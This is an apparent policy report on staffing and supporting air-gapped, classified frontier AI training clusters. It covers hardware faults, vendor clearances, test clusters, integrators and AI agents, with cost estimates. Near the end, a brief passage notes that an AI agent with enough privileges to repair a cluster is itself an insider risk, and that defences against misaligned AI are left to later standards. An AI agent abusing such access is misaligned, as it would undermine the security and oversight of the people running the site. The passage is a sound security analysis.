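A GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, so a site might be able to clear a failed board and return it. But the board can also carry flash chips that store firmware and keep their contents without power, so a cautious security officer might refuse to release any part of the board.

Drives are harder to release. A firmware bug at Meta made some drives read-only. A classified site could not have overwritten the data on those drives, so it would probably have had to keep or destroy them, and their maker would have had to look for the bug without them.

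If a drive or GPU sells widely, the maker can often learn about most of the same defects from parts that commercial sites return. The loss is greater if the classified site is among the first to run a new product, or if a fault appears only during the site's particular work.

Silent data corruption could easily be such a fault. A chip may pass the vendor's standard tests but give wrong answers in certain calculations. A commercial laboratory can send the vendor the chip and the calculation that exposed it, but a classified laboratory may be unable to send either. At the rate of numerical faults in Meta's later job, these faults would affect about 100 servers a year in a 100,000-GPU cluster. The site's staff could run the vendor's test programs on those servers and release the results, though the tests might miss a fault that appears only in the classified job.

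The site could also do some of the analysis itself, perhaps with the equipment it would use to inspect new hardware under the draft SL5 standard. Someone who knows the chip's design would probably still have to interpret the results.

### Faults that appear only at full scale

Most commercial support is already remote, and none of NVIDIA's four tuning investigations seems to have needed a visit. This is good evidence that vendor engineers don't have to be next to the machine, but it doesn't show that they can work without a live connection, which an air gap would remove.

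NVIDIA also offers support based on reproducible test cases, which are better evidence. If a fault appears on eight GPUs, the laboratory can often send an unclassified program that triggers it. But some of the worst faults, such as Lablup's slow data loading and Meta's 8,000-GPU slowdown, disappear on small machines. Even a permanent unclassified test cluster would help only with faults that appear at its size.

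If Meta's fault had occurred behind an air gap, a vendor would have had to rely on relayed questions and logs. To find the two causes, a network-card setting and a monitoring tool, someone had to look at the network, the servers and the training job together. Reviewers would probably have withheld much of that information, even though an operator could have described both causes in a sentence without revealing anything about the model.

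Testing at full scale is expensive whether the engineer is on site or remote. At $3 per accelerator per hour, a 20-minute test on 100,000 accelerators uses $100,000 of computing time. A day's delay on a stopped cluster costs $7.2 million, as much as 72 such tests, so it makes sense for a site to run every test the vendor might want before sending out the first results. If the cluster is only 10% slower than normal, a day's delay costs as much as about seven tests, and the site would have to choose tests more carefully.

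A classified laboratory with network engineers as good as Meta's might need the vendor only to explain what a setting does in one phone call. Without such engineers, it would need a vendor engineer with access to the whole running job, who would have to be cleared if the site were air-gapped.

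## Ways to need fewer cleared vendor engineers

A programme that can't clear enough vendor engineers can try to arrange its work so that it seldom needs them. It can do this in several ways for bring-up, tuning and routine repair, but a new fault in the vendor's own firmware or chips is harder to plan around.

### Bring-up before classified data arrives

The American weapons laboratories already start machines on open work and move them to classified work later. El Capitan, a $600 million supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), handles classified tasks for the nuclear stockpile, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). HPE built it with AMD's chips. *El Capitan System Readiness* describes how HPE's staff installed the computing hardware in spring 2024. Administrators got access in June, the first users worked on one of Livermore's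 unclassified networks, and the laboratory accepted the machine in October. In January 2025, about ten months after the first delivery, a reporter could still take a phone inside the machine, though the area normally bans electronics, according to ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025). With no classified data on the machine, HPE had less need to send cleared staff, though it may have done so anyway.

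Venado, at Los Alamos, is a closer comparison because it uses NVIDIA's GPUs and runs AI models. It opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on open science (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*, 2025). The laboratory then moved it to a classified network, where it was running OpenAI's reasoning models by August 2025, according to NNSA (2025), the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories. Early hardware faults therefore had a year to appear while outside engineers could still get in easily. However, running a finished model is much less demanding than training one, so Venado shows only that a cluster can start with open work and then move to a classified network.

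A frontier laboratory could hardly keep a cluster on open work for a year, because classified work would then begin just before the next generation of accelerators arrived. Oracle's work on the GB200 in Batam and CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin rack were 15 months apart. A delay of a month or two is more realistic. If the laboratory has no useful unclassified work to run, each extra month on 100,000 accelerators costs $216 million at $3 per accelerator per hour.

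Uncleared engineers could also tamper with the firmware before they leave. A careful site would inspect the hardware, reinstall the firmware from verified copies, and have its own cleared staff repeat the tests. But reinstalling can bring back problems the engineers had already solved, such as wrong firmware settings like those in Meta's 8,000-GPU job.

For the next hardware generation, the site could build a separate hall and keep it unclassified until the new machines work. Uncleared engineers could enter that hall, but they couldn't test its connection to the classified cluster. If a training job had to span both halls, cleared staff would have to bring up the network between them. Installing the new racks in the existing hall would be worse, because every uncleared engineer would need an escort. The programme therefore has to plan for the separate hall when it designs the building.

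Firmware updates come too often for a site to clear every drive and memory chip in the cluster each time. Cleared staff would have to install the updates, ideally after someone had tested them on similar machines elsewhere.

### Spare servers and slower repair

Spare servers let a site leave broken machines alone until a cleared technician is free. On the earlier estimate for 100,000 GPUs, slowing repairs from two days to two weeks would keep another 566 servers out of use. They hold 4,528 accelerators, which cost:

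4,528 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $119 million a year

The 14 technicians who could do the same repairs promptly would cost about $4 million a year, even if paid at the top of NVIDIA's advertised range for its intelligence architect. If only one interruption in five needed a repair, the spares would still cost $24 million. Spares are therefore an expensive way to avoid clearing technicians, and make more sense as cover during the months when technicians are waiting for their clearances.

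Spares are more worthwhile when they avoid a difficult diagnosis. At Meta's rate of numerical faults, a site with 100,000 GPUs could retire every affected server and lose 0.8% of its capacity a year. No vendor engineer would have to examine those servers, though the laboratory's own staff would still have to find them.

NVIDIA's cloud service combines spares with software that excludes bad nodes and restarts jobs. NVIDIA reports that hardware failures caused less than 1% downtime in its own training runs on 2,000 to 10,000 GPUs in 2024 and 2025. It defines downtime as:

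downtime = checkpoint time + number of errors × (detection time + recovery time)

If a cluster ten times as large had ten times as many errors, and each took as long to deal with, the 1% could become 10%. To prevent that, the software would have to get faster as the cluster grew. NVIDIA also had an advantage that customers lack, because it both ran the cluster and designed its chips.

Nevo suggests that the government might build strategic reserves of critical AI components, like the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. But the firmware on stored parts would go out of date, and a reserve is useless if every part in it has the same bug.

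### An unclassified test cluster

Livermore keeps Tuolumne, a smaller machine similar in design to El Capitan, in the same data centre but outside the classified network. Livermore's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) describes it as an unclassified sibling for open science. Livermore also likes to deploy early hardware so that it can fix problems before a main system arrives. Experts from the weapons laboratories, HPE and AMD work on this together in what they call a Center of Excellence.

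A frontier laboratory could use a test cluster in the same way. Uncleared product engineers could log in remotely, load firmware that logs extra data, and take failed parts away to cut open. The laboratory would also run new firmware there first, and so catch many bad updates before they reached the classified cluster.

How much this helps depends on the size of the test cluster. One 1,152-GPU pod of NVIDIA's reference design would cost about $30 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour. It would have been large enough to reproduce Lablup's slow data loading or the GB300 slowdown, but not the slowdown in Meta's 8,000-GPU job. A cluster of 8,000 GPUs would cost $210 million a year and might still not reproduce that slowdown, because Meta's job ran across several data centres. The laboratory could recover part of the cost by running open research on the test cluster between investigations.

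The test cluster also has to stay matched to the classified one, because a different BIOS setting or library version can hide a fault. Whoever runs the test cluster therefore needs a list of the versions on the classified one. A security officer might not want uncleared vendor staff to have that list, since an attacker could use it to look for known weaknesses.

Some faults won't appear on a test cluster of any size. Silent data corruption usually comes from a defect in one particular chip, which the test cluster doesn't contain. To reproduce a fault that depends on the secret model, engineers also need an unclassified job that behaves like the model.

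### Integrators trained by the vendor

An integrator assembles and supports systems made from other companies' products. HPE does this for the weapons laboratories, with AMD's accelerators in El Capitan and NVIDIA's in Mission. Defence contractors such as Leidos, CoreWeave's partner in its plan for SCIFs, could do something similar. Many of their employees already have clearances, so the programme would wait only for training and for its own approval of each person.

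Trained integrators could do most of the work that has a written procedure, including cabling, updating firmware, running acceptance tests and replacing parts. They could also do a good deal of tuning, since an integrator who had studied NVIDIA's four published investigations could check for the same problems elsewhere.

However, the training would go out of date. An engineer who stays at one classified site sees only that site's faults, while the vendor's engineers keep learning from many customers. The integrator could send its people to commercial clusters for part of each year, preferably in the first months of a new hardware generation, when the procedures are still incomplete, as in Batam. If each engineer spent three months a year away, a team of ten would have to grow to 13 or 14, which would add roughly $1 million a year in salaries. That is much less than the $7.2 million cost of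 a day's delay on a stopped cluster.

Integrators are much less useful when the repair requires a change to the product. HPE's staff can install an AMD accelerator but may not be able to rewrite its firmware. Chip makers might also be reluctant to share source code with HPE, because it sells machines containing their competitors' chips. A government with a large enough order could make access to the code a condition of the contract.

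### In-house specialists and Google's chips

A laboratory can also employ the specialists itself. They would get their clearances along with the rest of the staff and would be more likely than a vendor's engineers to have a need-to-know for the training code. Livermore has done some of this for El Capitan, which uses an operating system stack shared by the three weapons laboratories and allocates resources with Livermore's own software, Flux. According to Livermore, both had to work with HPE's software from the first day. Meta, Zyphra and Infrawaves have likewise replaced parts of their vendors' software.

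If a laboratory hired all 40 product engineers in the middle estimate at $287,500 each, it would pay $11.5 million a year, though people this scarce may well cost more. A harder problem is that accelerators in an SL5 site's Weight Enclaves accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. A specialist at the laboratory could find a firmware bug and write a fix, but would then have to explain the fix to the vendor and wait for a signature.

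Google is the best test case for how much in-house knowledge helps, because it designs the TPU, runs data centres and develops frontier models. At a classified Google site, the people who trained the model and the people who wrote the TPU's compiler would both work for Google, so it could get one facility clearance for both groups instead of waiting for a supplier to get its own. It would not have to negotiate for source code, and it could presumably sign its own firmware. If the model and the chip worked badly together, nobody would have to decide which company was responsible.

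The engineers who wrote the compiler would still need clearances and a need-to-know. A British firmware designer would be no easier to clear at Google than at NVIDIA, and Google would have to follow the same rule against building a cache of cleared staff. An uncleared TPU engineer would have to work from reviewed logs or short test programs, as an outside vendor's uncleared engineers do. In-house chips would therefore make it easier to find and direct the right people, but would do little to get them access to the site.

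Google is also an outside vendor to other laboratories. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) describes Anthropic as training and running its models on Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has made deals with Broadcom and AMD to add custom chips to its NVIDIA fleet. Using several kinds of chip gives a laboratory more choice of suppliers, but each kind needs its own specialists. A classified site might be easier to staff if it used only one kind.

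Chip designers can also prevent some security problems years before a site opens, without seeing a classified cluster. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's CPU for memory protection that the accelerator itself should control under the draft SL5 standard. They warn that such features take years to develop, so laboratories have to approach vendors while the chip's design can still change. Google can prioritize such features in its own chips, but a laboratory that buys its chips has to persuade the supplier.

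### Automated diagnosis

Software can now narrow the search for a fault to a few machines, but engineers still have to confirm the cause. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent has run for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. The system continuously records the servers' CPU activity, how long each phase of training takes, and how long each kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator) runs. This slows training by less than 2%, compared with 5% to 30% for ordinary detailed recording tools. The system looks for training steps that took too long, then for the GPUs that delayed them, and finally for the kernel that slowed down. Engineers then examine fewer than ten suspect GPUs instead of tens of thousands.

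In one job on 4,096 GPUs, faults that slowed the work without raising an error wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the computing time. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a 7% loss would cost about $184 million a year. ARGUS has also found slow GPUs that looked like network faults because the other GPUs were waiting for them. A site that could tell the difference would be less likely to call in an engineer from the wrong company.

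The system could also help with remote support. It compresses each GPU's kernel records from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes per training step. For 100,000 GPUs, one step would produce 270 megabytes of summaries instead of a terabyte of records, and staff could easily carry the summaries out of an air-gapped site. Security reviewers would still have to read them carefully, because kernel names and timings could reveal how the model works.

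Some triage needs only a simple rule, which a laboratory's cleared staff could apply without calling anyone. In NVIDIA's example, an invalid number that appears at the same training step and in the same part of the job, even on different machines, probably comes from an error in the application. If the invalid number keeps appearing on one machine without that pattern, the hardware is the more likely cause.

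### AI agents

AI agents, which can use tools and carry out many steps on their own, could take over more of the work, but evidence that they can diagnose training clusters is still limited. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey from November, identifies *TSGuard* (2025) as the most direct example. TSGuard builds a knowledge base from engineers' records of past faults, follows the steps an expert would take, and prepares a ticket for human staff when it can't solve the problem. New hardware has few past faults to learn from, but a vendor could supply records from its commercial customers if they agreed, since data can enter an air-gapped site more easily than it can leave.

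An agent may also find the faulty component without understanding what went wrong. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in microservices, the small connected programs behind many online services. Agents that identified the right component often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. This hardly matters if the site can replace one bad server, but if the fault is in firmware on every server, someone has to understand it to correct it. A prototype that guards against the agents' common mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so better software around the same models may solve part of the problem.

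OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded without human help in the company's own work. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Monitoring resembles the first stage of failure triage. Writing serving code is closer to performance tuning, but it concerns finished models, so it is only a rough guide to training. Neither category includes correcting a vendor's firmware.

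Agents are improving fast. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers gave to agents. Even so, a programme aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029 would be unwise to plan as if agents will be no better than they are in 2026.

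Results on AI-written kernels suggest that agents can already do some of a vendor's tuning if experts guide and test them. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) used agents to write kernels for a contest on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Across all five operations, the kernels ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the versions supplied with the contest. They were faster when experts gave the agents directions and reference code than when the agents worked alone, so a classified laboratory would still need some people who understood the accelerator.

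Fast kernels do not always make a model much faster. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents for a total of 6,900 hours against the kernels in widely used software for running models. On their own, the agents' kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the existing ones, but complete models ran at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels worked without changes. Of the best kernels for whole layers of a model, 37% broke when the same agent's lower-level kernels were also active.

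A gain of 1.25 times would still be very valuable, because 80,000 accelerators could then do the work of 100,000. To get it safely, the laboratory would have to test each new kernel inside the complete model. Thiergart and colleagues allow AI models to run their own experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, so agents could first try hundreds of kernels there. The laboratory could then submit only the best for testing and signing.

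Agents could also examine information that the laboratory cannot show to a vendor. The laboratory could run its own model inside the air gap to compare the training code, the network records and the model's weights. But an agent with enough privileges to repair a cluster is itself an insider risk, and the draft standard leaves specific defences against misaligned AI to later versions.

Agents also can't replace a cable or a failed GPU. Unless the site had suitable robots, it would need as many technicians as before.

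### Sites with fixed software

RAND proposes avoiding many of these problems by building secure data centres only for inference (running trained models). Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts behave as specified. The site would have only the features it needed. RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as drawbacks of the design, and recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND thinks builders could start today with proven technology.

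If a site rarely changed its software, vendor engineers would have much less work. They could finish tuning before the site opened, and new faults should become rarer as the same programs run day after day. A hardware failure would also do less damage, because a site could run many separate copies of a model and lose only one of them. Vendors would still have to supply parts and the occasional security update.

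Research training fits this design less well because researchers keep changing the software. A new model may multiply matrices of different shapes or send messages of different sizes, and either change can expose a fault nobody has seen before. Researchers also want new accelerators early, when faults are still common, and one failure can interrupt a whole training job.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly envision SL5 for a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. Agents there would write and run new code all day, so fixed software would defeat the purpose of the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that preventing the most capable states from obtaining valuable research methods could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

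A laboratory could compromise by freezing the software for one long training run. It would develop and debug the code elsewhere, sign it once and leave it unchanged during the run, which would last about two months for a model like Llama 3. This would reduce new faults during the run, though some might still appear only at full scale. If the methods were secret, the cluster used for development would need protection too, and its vendors' engineers would face the same rules.

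The table compares how far each option could replace cleared vendor engineers in each kind of work.

| Substitute | Bring-up | Tuning | Routine repair | Novel faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bring-up before classified data arrives | Most of it, but later hardware needs a separate hall | Good with public models | None once classified work starts | Only those that appear early |
| Spare servers | Little | None | Allows slower repair, at a high price | Good if only a few servers are faulty |
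| Unclassified test cluster | Good for rehearsals and firmware trials | Good with public models | Little | Good if the fault appears at that size |
| Integrators trained by the vendor | Good once procedures exist | Good for known problems | Good | Poor without source code |
| In-house specialists | Good | Good | Good, but a waste of their skills | Good for diagnosis, but others' firmware needs the maker's signature |
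| Automation and AI agents | Good for running tests | Good with expert guidance | Finds faulty machines, but people replace parts | Narrows the search |
| Fixed software, for inference only | Little | Good after the site opens | Little | Fewer faults, but unsuitable for research |
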